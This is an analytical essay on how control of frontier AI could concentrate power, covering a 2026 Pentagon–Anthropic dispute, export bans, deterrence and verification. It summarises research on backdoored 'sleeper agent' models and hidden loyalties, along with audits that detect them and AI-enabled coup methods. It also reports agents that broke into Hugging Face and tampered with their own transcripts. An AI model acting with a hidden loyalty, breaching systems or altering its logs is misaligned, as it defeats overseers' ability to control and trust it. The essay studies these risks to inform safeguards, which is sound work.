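A few people could use control of access to take power if their AI were far stronger than anyone else's and could replace most of the people whose help they would otherwise need. Neither was true in 2026, but fast self-improvement could make both true. Heads of government and of AI companies would both be in a position to try. The US government and Anthropic have already clashed over who sets the limits on military AI. In 2026 the government blacklisted the company after it refused to drop two restrictions on the use of Claude, and federal courts disagreed about whether the blacklisting was lawful.

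### Why rulers need other people

No ruler can police a country, collect its taxes and run its power stations alone. In *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), the philosopher David Hume wrote that even a sultan who drove his subjects like animals had to win over his own guards. People can therefore stop a ruler by refusing to help. When soldiers seized Berlin in the Kapp Putsch of March 1920, civil servants ignored the new government, the central bank refused to give it money and workers went on strike. The putsch collapsed within days. In August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev failed on its third day.

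Rulers' need for willing helpers has never been a reliable check on their power, since many dictators have found enough of them. AI could weaken this check further by doing the work of people who might refuse. Replacing soldiers would take huge numbers of drones and robots, which factories need years to build, but replacing officials mostly takes computation. The East German secret police employed about 90,000 people to watch a population of 16 million. OpenAI can generate ten trillion tokens a day, or about 29,000 for every American, which is more than most people say in a day. A government with that much computation could have AI analyse every conversation it managed to record, without relying on clerks who might object or leak.

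Rulers also need workers, because workers' taxes fund the government. If AI produced most of a country's wealth, a general strike like the one in 1920 would hurt the government much less.

### Three ways to seize power with AI

*AI-enabled coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power.

The most visible way to take power is to replace people with AI systems that are loyal to a single leader. A president could introduce military drones for an ordinary reason, such as keeping soldiers out of danger. If the drones follow the president's orders even when those orders are illegal, the president could use them to surround the parliament.

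A leader could also give AI systems a hidden loyalty. The systems would appear to serve the army or the public, pass their security tests and later act for the leader. There is some evidence that such a loyalty would be hard to remove. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and code with security holes when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Inspectors may still find a hidden loyalty if they have enough access to the system. In a 2025 experiment led by Samuel Marks of Anthropic, four teams examined a model with a hidden objective. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which had neither, did not.

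Access control most directly affects the third way, in which a few people keep the strongest AI to themselves and use it to plan, hack, design weapons and persuade. Chan and colleagues mention targeted persuasion of key decision-makers as one way that people with secret access could threaten existing institutions. Such a group could gain a lot of power before it did anything that looked like a coup.

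| Method | What a head of government could do | What a company leader could do |
|---|---|---|
| AI loyal to one person | Replace soldiers and officials who might refuse | Replace employees who might refuse or warn outsiders |
| Hidden loyalty | Press a supplier to build it in | Build it into models that the government buys |
| Exclusive access | Keep others out through secrecy or export law | Keep the best model inside the company |

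A head of government has armed forces and legal powers but needs a company to train the models, and a company leader who can train them has no army. The two would therefore be much more dangerous working together than apart. Open quarrels between them hurt business, but show that they are not working together.

### How self-improvement would make exclusive access more dangerous

The faster AI improves, the larger the advantage from a fixed lead in time. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a three-month lead gives about 1.8 times as much of it, but the same lead would give about 300 times as much if progress became ten times as fast. Courts, journalists and legislators using a model three months old could then find it very hard to follow what people with the newest model were doing.

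Self-improvement would also leave fewer people in the laboratory. AI companies have had to listen to their staff because they could not replace them. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, in which the company's AI analysed drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google decided not to renew the contract. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who was back within five days. Staff do not always use their power to check their boss, since OpenAI's employees overruled the board that was supposed to supervise him. But if AI agents did nearly all the research, a chief executive could ignore both petitions and threats to leave.

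Good intentions would not be much protection. The economist Tyler Cowen (2026), in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, draws on a book by the journalist Kevin Roose about the rivalry between Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk. Cowen concludes that each man sincerely believes that his own company would serve the world best by winning and that the others cannot be trusted with such powerful AI. Someone who believes that has a reason to keep the strongest model to himself even if he does not want to rule anybody.

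### Slowing every company but one

Controls meant to stop a few people from taking power could also help them take it. Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed controls could let a government slow research at every company except one it favours. Suppose each company completes a round of improvement every three months, and four rounds make its models ten times as efficient to train. A 90-day wait after each round would limit companies that obeyed it to two rounds a year. The models of a company that escaped the rule would be about three times as efficient to train as its rivals' models after one year, and ten times after two.

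Officials could favor one company without writing an exemption into the law, by approving its applications in a day while they keep asking another company for more documents. A fixed deadline for decisions and published waiting times would make this much easier to notice.

### What the Pentagon and Anthropic each wanted

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute that followed. In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a new military use of Claude. The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass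 surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic said that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that legislators had not written surveillance law with AI in mind. The restrictions on these two uses existed only in the contract. Once the Pentagon had the model, Anthropic could not alter it or switch it off. Anthropic also could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude, so it might never have found out if the Pentagon had signed the contract and then broken it.

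The Pentagon objected to a private company having any say over lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. That would be a serious problem in the middle of a battle. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, defended the Pentagon on similar grounds. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier creates uncertainty for the military when it reserves control over lawful uses of an essential technology.

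On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". He said that if it refused, he would either declare the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because together they imply that Claude is both too dangerous to use and too important to do without.

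Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The ban went far beyond ending a contract, since it would have stopped a firm that made army boots from using Claude for its accounts.

The formal designation followed on 3 March, under a power Congress had created to keep adversaries from sabotaging military computer systems. Michael set out all of the government's reasons in a four-page memo. He called Anthropic hostile and warned that it could disable Claude during a military operation. But the day after the designation, he wrote to Amodei that they were "very close here" to agreeing on a contract.

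### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic (2026) explained in a brief that Hegseth had designated it under two laws, so the company had to fight in two courts.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A defence procurement law from 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Also in dispute | Trump's order to agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors | Nothing further |
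| First decision | 26 March: blocked the government's actions for the time being | 8 April: refused to pause the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: for the government, by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair procedure. She found no evidence that the company would sabotage its own model. The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could reach into a model the Pentagon was already using, and argued instead that the company might supply a poisoned update. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings people cannot read. Its remaining argument was that it did not trust Anthropic, partly because of what the company had said in the press. Lin noted that the Pentagon could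 still choose another supplier.

The appeals court in Washington saw the dispute very differently. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating the continued use of Claude as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, considered balancing the risks of new technology to be the secretary's responsibility.

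At the court arguments in May, Katsas said that AI in three months would be "totally different from the AI of today", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). He reasoned that the military would soon need a newer model, so it had to consider what Anthropic might put into that one. This is a good point, and faster self-improvement would strengthen it, because a buyer who replaces a model every few months has to trust the supplier again each time. But it applies to every AI company. Judge Karen Henderson, who later dissented, saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach". Anthropic's lawyer argued that the Pentagon could decline to buy a model that did not suit it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

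On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. Axios, in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), expected the government to appeal the California ruling.

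Together, the two rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems, including those its contractors run. They do not let the government enforce Trump's wider ban or forbid contractors from using Claude for unrelated work.

### Who sets limits on government use?

Neither court gave Anthropic a right to decide how the military uses AI. The company could refuse to sell on the Pentagon's terms, but it could not stop the Pentagon from buying elsewhere. Hegseth had told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised its concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. One company's refusal can delay a use of AI or make it more expensive, but can't prevent it while a competitor is willing to sell.

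It would also be odd for a company to have the final say. Voters cannot remove Amodei, and a different chief executive might have objected to defending an ally rather than to surveillance. But "all lawful uses" is a weak limit when the law is out of date, and the executive branch is usually the first to decide what the law allows. Congress is the natural body to set limits on autonomous weapons and AI surveillance. A statute would bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it chose, and no company would have to risk its business to defend those limits.

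The dispute also shows how much pressure a government can put on a company that says no. Anthropic told the California court that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, so other suppliers now know how much they could lose by refusing. Anthropic could afford to fight two lawsuits at once, but a smaller company might have given in immediately.

### Reasons to think a takeover would fail

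In *Sometimes it is hard to solve for the equilibrium* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), Cowen doubts that the US government has as much power over AI companies as June's export directive suggested. He writes that the government needs the companies to stay in business and keep ahead of China, and that the companies need foreign researchers and customers. He adds that Washington wants to gain influence by offering access to other countries, so it cannot withhold access from everyone. He considers a rule limiting access to US citizens unenforceable. He also thinks the government could not nationalise the companies and then run them well, and he expects open models to keep improving.

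Cowen guessed that the government would strengthen some of its own systems and then allow the model back, perhaps with extra safeguards. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a new safeguard less than three weeks later. Cowen notes in *A Dangerous Turn in AI* that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Board, so he is not a neutral observer. But his list does not depend on that role, and most of it fits what happened.

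The limits Cowen describes apply best to a government that wants a healthy AI industry. Someone trying to seize power might not care about foreign customers or a successful stock market listing. Self-improvement would also weaken some of the limits. If AI did the research, a government would need foreign researchers much less and might be able to run a nationalised laboratory with a small staff. His argument is strong for 2026 but could become much weaker just when a takeover became possible.

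Competition among AI companies is a more general protection. Cowen would like the leading companies to end up with roughly equal capabilities, which would leave none able to overpower the others. Open-weight models also help, but an intelligence explosion could weaken both protections by widening the gaps between models. Even if the companies stayed evenly matched, they could all obey the same president.

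Courts gave Anthropic some protection. Judge Lin blocked the government's actions 27 days after Trump's order, and the government complied. But a final ruling took six months, and the other court let a second designation stand. Courts also depend on officials to carry out their orders, so replacing those officials with AI loyal to one leader would weaken the courts.

The case also gives a reason not to expect too much of human officials. Several agencies began cutting off Claude on the same Friday that Trump posted his order, and Lin later ruled that eight civilian agencies had acted unlawfully in following it. Many more people would refuse to shoot at protesters than to cancel a software service. So the need for human cooperation seems to be a much better check on shocking orders than on merely illegal ones, and a patient leader could take power through a long series of orders that are illegal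 but not shocking.

### Which safeguards would help?

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should refuse illegal orders. This could replace part of the check that soldiers and officials provide now, and even improve on it, because a well-trained model would not obey for fear of losing its job. It would work best for flagrant crimes, such as an order to arrest opposition legislators, and is much harder when the law is unclear. In the Anthropic case, an AI agent asked in March to draft the designation would have had to answer a question on which federal judges later disagreed. In such cases the agent could take only steps that a court could later reverse, and report the disagreement to someone outside the chain of command. Law-following also fails if a leader first gets the law changed, or if the model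 has a hidden loyalty that tests miss.

Published rules of behaviour would let outsiders see what a model is supposed to refuse. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells it not to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. But the constitution covers the company's general models, and some specialised models follow different rules. The public most needs to know the rules for military models, but is least likely to see them. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments publish key information about the AI they use. A government could publish its models' rules on coups and domestic surveillance without revealing anything useful to an enemy. Publishing rules does not prove that a model follows them, so inspectors would also need the kind of access that the three successful teams had in Marks's experiment.

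If someone independent can read the logs of how people use a model, they could find out whether anyone was breaking the rules. The version of Claude that the Pentagon used recorded a risk score for each request, but Anthropic could not see the scores. Withholding them is reasonable to protect military secrets, but it leaves the Pentagon to check itself. Federal agencies have inspectors general to do such checks, but Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. Auditors who answer to Congress would be harder to remove.

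Company leaders need to be audited as much as officials do. Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* that the commitment several companies signed at the White House in September leaves audits to their own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties. A chief executive who controlled the board would face no real check. The logs must also be kept where the AI systems they describe cannot alter them. According to Chan and colleagues, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to tamper with their own transcripts.

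Legislatures, courts and civil society would need strong AI of their own to make sense of this information. A congressional committee with ten staff cannot read the logs of a million agents, but it could have another company's model search them. Chan and colleagues propose buying AI tools specifically to strengthen the checks between branches of government. Congress and the courts should buy theirs directly, so that a president cannot cut them off. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which does much of the executive branch's purchasing, arranged to supply Claude to all three branches. The following February it suspended Anthropic's models on its own platform as soon as Trump gave the order.

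Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. How much this helps depends on whether one supplier's system can launch an attack alone. Suppose each of three suppliers has an independent 5% chance of having built a hidden loyalty into its system. If any one system can launch an attack alone, the chance that at least one is compromised is about 14%, compared with 5% for a single supplier. If all three have to agree before an attack, the chance that all are compromised is about one in 8,000. The suppliers would also have to be independent in how they train their models. If two of them had trained their models on the answers of the third's, all three might share the same hidden loyalty.

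## What happens between countries when one controls access?

A country that controls access to the best AI makes its allies dependent on its decisions, and it gives its rivals a reason to catch up, steal the technology or sabotage it. Allied governments experienced this dependence in June 2026, when the United States refused to exempt them from its ban on foreign users of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Sabotage to stop a rival's AI project has so far only been proposed. Governments signed two declarations on frontier AI in autumn 2026, but neither promises any country access to a model, and the United States and China were not among the first to sign.

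### What allies lost and how they responded

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met in Evian, France, a few days after the directive. Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, asked for an exemption for British citizens and companies. Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026), citing the New York Post, reports that an American official called the idea "completely illogical". The official had a point, because each exempted country would have added millions of people who might pass the technology on. But the directive treated Britain like Russia, and Dominican Republic Post's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026) points out that it applied equally to countries that share intelligence with Washington and have defence treaties with it.

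The practical loss was modest, since Anthropic's older models kept working and Fable 5 came back after 18 days, but the loss of confidence was much larger. *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* (Key, 2026) warns that British companies that build on American models would be a step behind if such blocks became frequent. The European Commission said the controls "should not be discriminatory" (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). French President Emmanuel Macron called the American reaction "strictly nationalist". *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported that he led talks at Evian on getting the most advanced models to users through "trusted partners".

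According to *Mythos Export Controls?* (Kim, 2026), the French prime minister said four days after the directive that France would adopt a model based on technology from the French company Mistral. He added that the intelligence agency DGSI would replace the American software firm Palantir with a French one. Intelligence agencies don't usually choose a supplier in four days, so the government had probably been planning to replace Palantir before the directive.

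The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) notes that running American services on computers in France would not prevent a shutdown, so this popular remedy would not have helped in June. The council wants Europe to build its own frontier models with part of the computing power that European governments pay for. It also sees a chance to hire the foreign researchers whom the directive barred from using their own employers' models.

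A quicker backup is to download an open-weight model. In Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*, a security executive said that even American companies were rushing to sign backup contracts with foreign suppliers of such models. A model four months behind the best is good enough for a hospital summarising patients' notes with AI, but it may not be for a bank whose attackers have the newest model. Fast self-improvement would leave the backup further behind, because the best models would improve much more in four months.

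### The threat of sabotage

An ally that loses access can complain to Washington, but a rival that expects to stay shut out may consider force. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) bases a theory of deterrence on this possibility. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who was then head of the data company Scale AI.

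Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that no great power would let another get superintelligence alone. If the leading state lost control of its AI, every country would be in danger, and if it kept control, it could dominate the others. Rivals would therefore disable the project before it succeeded, and a state that expected this would not start an all-out attempt. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which an attack by either side would destroy both. They think it already describes the situation between the AI powers.

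In their example of how a conflict might escalate, a rival begins by spying. It then secretly steals model weights or sabotages training runs, for instance by making chips fail more often. If that isn't enough, it openly launches cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, then missile strikes. Finally, it threatens targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest several ways to keep such a conflict small. States would tell each other in advance which actions they would respond to and how. They would build large data centres far from cities and let inspectors distinguish a bid for dominance from an ordinary chatbot service. A state that fears sabotage has a reason to accept those inspections. Hendrycks and colleagues are also sceptical of voluntary pauses, because armed forces want the abilities that a pause would forbid.

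All this requires a state to see its rival's project, judge how far it has got and stop it without starting a war.

### Seeing and judging a rival's progress

Hendrycks and colleagues consider spying on AI companies fairly easy. Satellites can find a giant data centre, and one unknown flaw in an iPhone or in the office chat program Slack could let spies read researchers' messages to each other. But a satellite picture doesn't show what the chips are doing. Chips in the same building could be used to answer customers' questions in the morning and run a million AI researchers in the afternoon. A self-improvement loop driven by better software could begin in existing data centres, without any new construction that satellites could detect.

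Judging progress is even harder. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states cannot observe each other's progress as reliably as the theory needs. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came unexpectedly close to the best American ones. Even METR, after eleven weeks at Anthropic with the company's help, could give only a rough estimate of how much progress had sped up. A spy agency would need a better estimate than that and would have to get it from stolen messages.

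A state could watch for fully automated AI research, which comes before superintelligence and is a clearer threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues call this an "intelligence recursion", and imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person. But companies hand research over to AI gradually, so there may be no particular day on which a spy could report that the recursion had started.

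Access controls make foreign governments more likely to misjudge how capable a model is. When a company sells its best model around the world, those governments can test it themselves. If only approved Americans may use it, they have to guess, and a government that overestimates the model might attack a project that was no threat.

### Stopping a project without a war

The comparison with nuclear weapons fails because the timing is different. A country hit by nuclear missiles can still strike back from its submarines, so neither side gains much by going first. But sabotaging a rival's AI project works only until the project succeeds, so a government that fears being too late has a reason to attack early and on weak evidence. Rapid recursive self-improvement would leave even less time to weigh that evidence.

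The leading state might try to protect its project by burying the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that this would make it three to five times slower to build and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and that hackers and disloyal staff could still get in. Their argument is convincing for buildings and chips but less so for weights and methods, because a company can keep copies elsewhere. If the loop has already made training ten times as efficient when an attack destroys 90% of the chips, the company can still train models as capable as those it could train when the loop began.

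Past sabotage has mostly caused only delays. The Stuxnet computer worm wrecked about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, but Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack pushed Iraq into a more determined and more secret weapons programme. A delay can still be useful if governments use it to negotiate. Hendrycks and colleagues do not want the standoff to last for decades, and they expect it to give states a reason to accept verification.

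Secret sabotage carries another danger when AI builds AI. A country that corrupts a rival's training data wants the rival's model to work badly, but it might instead produce a capable model with bad aims, which would then help build its successors. The sabotage could therefore cause the loss of control it was meant to prevent. This seems to me the most serious weakness in the proposal, and better spying would not fix it.

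### China's chips, open models and export rules

China has good reason to fear an American lead, because it is short of chips. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. With fewer chips, China could run fewer AI researchers and experiments, so its self-improvement loop would probably be weaker even if its methods were equally good.

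Chinese companies have nevertheless released several of the best open-weight models. Nobody can switch off a model that a foreign hospital has already downloaded, which makes these releases attractive after June 2026. The hospital would still depend on China for the next version.

The Chinese government may soon have more say over which AI technologies leave the country. On 16 October it proposed export controls on 23 of them, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). The draft would cover running a restricted model abroad, but not using one through a website, an app or a programming interface. It would exempt technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and simplify licensing for other open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology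 would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

The Chinese draft is almost the reverse of the American directive. It restricts moving the technology but not the online service, whereas the US government stopped foreigners from using a service whose weights never left the company's machines. A clinic in Kenya that uses a Chinese model online would notice no change, but the company could still close the service to foreigners at any time.

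China's shortage of chips also affects which limits it might accept. China would prefer a cap on computation, which would restrict the United States more because the United States has more computing power to give up. A limit on research into better algorithms could hurt China more, because efficiency is its main way of making up for missing chips, so the United States would prefer that limit.

### The September call and the Paris declaration

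The September call appeared just before the UN Security Council met to discuss AI. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among the powers that had not signed. Three of them joined the Paris declaration, which came out of a meeting Macron hosted on 9 November.

The list of countries and companies in the Paris declaration changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six countries and ten companies. The later version, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI. It also adds "verification" to the areas that need immediate results.

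| | September call | Paris declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates; also the European Commission | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom |
| Companies | None | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Synthesia |
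| Testing | Mandatory tests before release, with enough access for independent evaluators | A common framework for evaluation, with non-sensitive findings published in a standard format |
| Incidents | Governments share reports of serious ones | Information sharing and early warning between governments and companies |
| Shutdown | No commitment | Developers build ways to shut models down, including during training and internal use |
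| International body | UN members explore one that can set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds | None proposed |
| Access to models | No commitment, but oversight should not widen the gap in access to AI's benefits | No commitment, but AI should be "widely available to all" |

The shutdown promise is unusual because it covers internal use, where a self-improvement loop would run. But the signatories did not agree on when a developer should shut a model down. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they set no shared limits on risk, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak. Google and Meta did not sign, and neither did the US government, although its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the talks.

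The United States could still have issued its directive if it had signed both documents before June. Neither text requires a government to warn its allies before cutting off a model, give them reasons or make an exception for their safety testers. The signatories of the September call want every region to have access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation, which would help a country judge a model but not use it. Allies might at least have learned about the bypass sooner through the Paris system of early warnings.

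There may be another chance in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20, a group of large economies. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Security Council that AI would be central to the discussions and that Britain wanted a single set of global standards, AsiaOne reported. At the same meeting, the American representative said his country wanted allies and partners to share in AI's benefits. Promising them notice before any shutdown would be a modest way to act on that.

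Countries without frontier companies can also bargain with access to their markets. Aguirre wants every country to bar AI companies from its market if they fail basic safety requirements. One small country could do little this way, but American companies would find it hard to give up the European Union's market.

### How to check an agreement

A treaty between the United States and China would be worth little if each side suspected the other of cheating. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, finds that states could eventually use six largely independent methods to check large-scale AI work. One relies on security features built into the chips, and two rely on separate monitoring devices attached to them. The other three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Much of the technology does not exist yet or has not faced serious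 attempts to defeat it, and Baker and colleagues warn that it would need safeguards against abuse.

If a data centre keeps tamper-proof records of its work, inspectors can rerun a random sample, rather than watch every calculation, and check whether it matches what the operator declared. If 1% of the work is secret training, a sample of 500 pieces will miss all of it less than 1% of the time. The inspectors would still need a way to do this without learning the other country's secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could read the code on site and report only whether the project complies. Both countries would then have to trust the inspecting AI, which might have a hidden loyalty.

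Secret data centres are a different problem, which gets worse as algorithms improve. Suppose a forbidden training run needs 100,000 chips today. If efficiency triples every year, the same run will need about 400 in five years, few enough to fit in an ordinary building. If a self-improvement loop raises efficiency tenfold a year, the number will fall that far in less than two and a half years. Inspectors would therefore have to check research as well as chips. Research is hard to photograph or count, so they would depend mostly on staff who are willing to talk. The governments that signed in Paris made a small start by promising secure channels for whistleblowers.

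In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research uses "Plan A" for the case where governments have enough political will for a strong international agreement. Such an agreement would mostly end the race and allow perhaps ten years of slower progress, with heavy investment in safety and security. The AI Futures Project presents its own plan for an agreement in *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026). A ten-year slowdown would need strict control of research from the start, because otherwise forbidden training runs would become easy to hide long before it ended.

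### The nuclear bargain

An agreement also has to offer something to countries that have no frontier AI. The usual model is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return they got help with peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but nine have it today. The treaty is only part of the reason, and the nuclear powers have kept their side of it poorly, but few arms agreements have a better record.

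Under a similar bargain for AI, a country might agree not to train models above a certain level and to report where its chips are. In return, it would get reliable use of other countries' models, a share of computing time and a place for its experts in safety testing.

The comparison fits badly in several ways. Power stations typically run on uranium enriched to 3–5%, while bombs need about 90%, so inspectors can measure the difference. With AI, the same model may be able to design both medicines and weapons, with only its safeguards to prevent the weapons. Restraint would also have to come from different countries. Kenya's promise not to build superintelligence would matter little to the United States, because Kenya could not build it anyway. The United States and China would have to make the most important promises, and neither needs the other's permission to use AI. A deal between them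 would look more like the missile treaties of the Cold War, which worked partly because each side could count the other's silos by satellite.

The nuclear bargain also left customers dependent on suppliers. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply fuel for India's Tarapur power station. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Congress tightened export rules and deliveries eventually stopped. France took over as supplier in 1982. The International Atomic Energy Agency now keeps a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for countries whose normal supply fails.

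A neutral host could keep a reserve of AI in the same way, with the weights of a good model and enough chips to run it. But a model may be out of date after a year, or much sooner if self-improvement is fast, while uranium is still useful after twenty. The host would need every new version, and the supplying country could refuse to send it. Suppliers could more easily promise never to withdraw the previous generation of models from countries that keep to the agreement. They would give up little by doing so, because open-weight models would soon be nearly as good. A hospital abroad could then plan on having the older model if the newest one were withdrawn, rather than relying on luck as in June 2026, when Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available while Fable 5 was unavailable.
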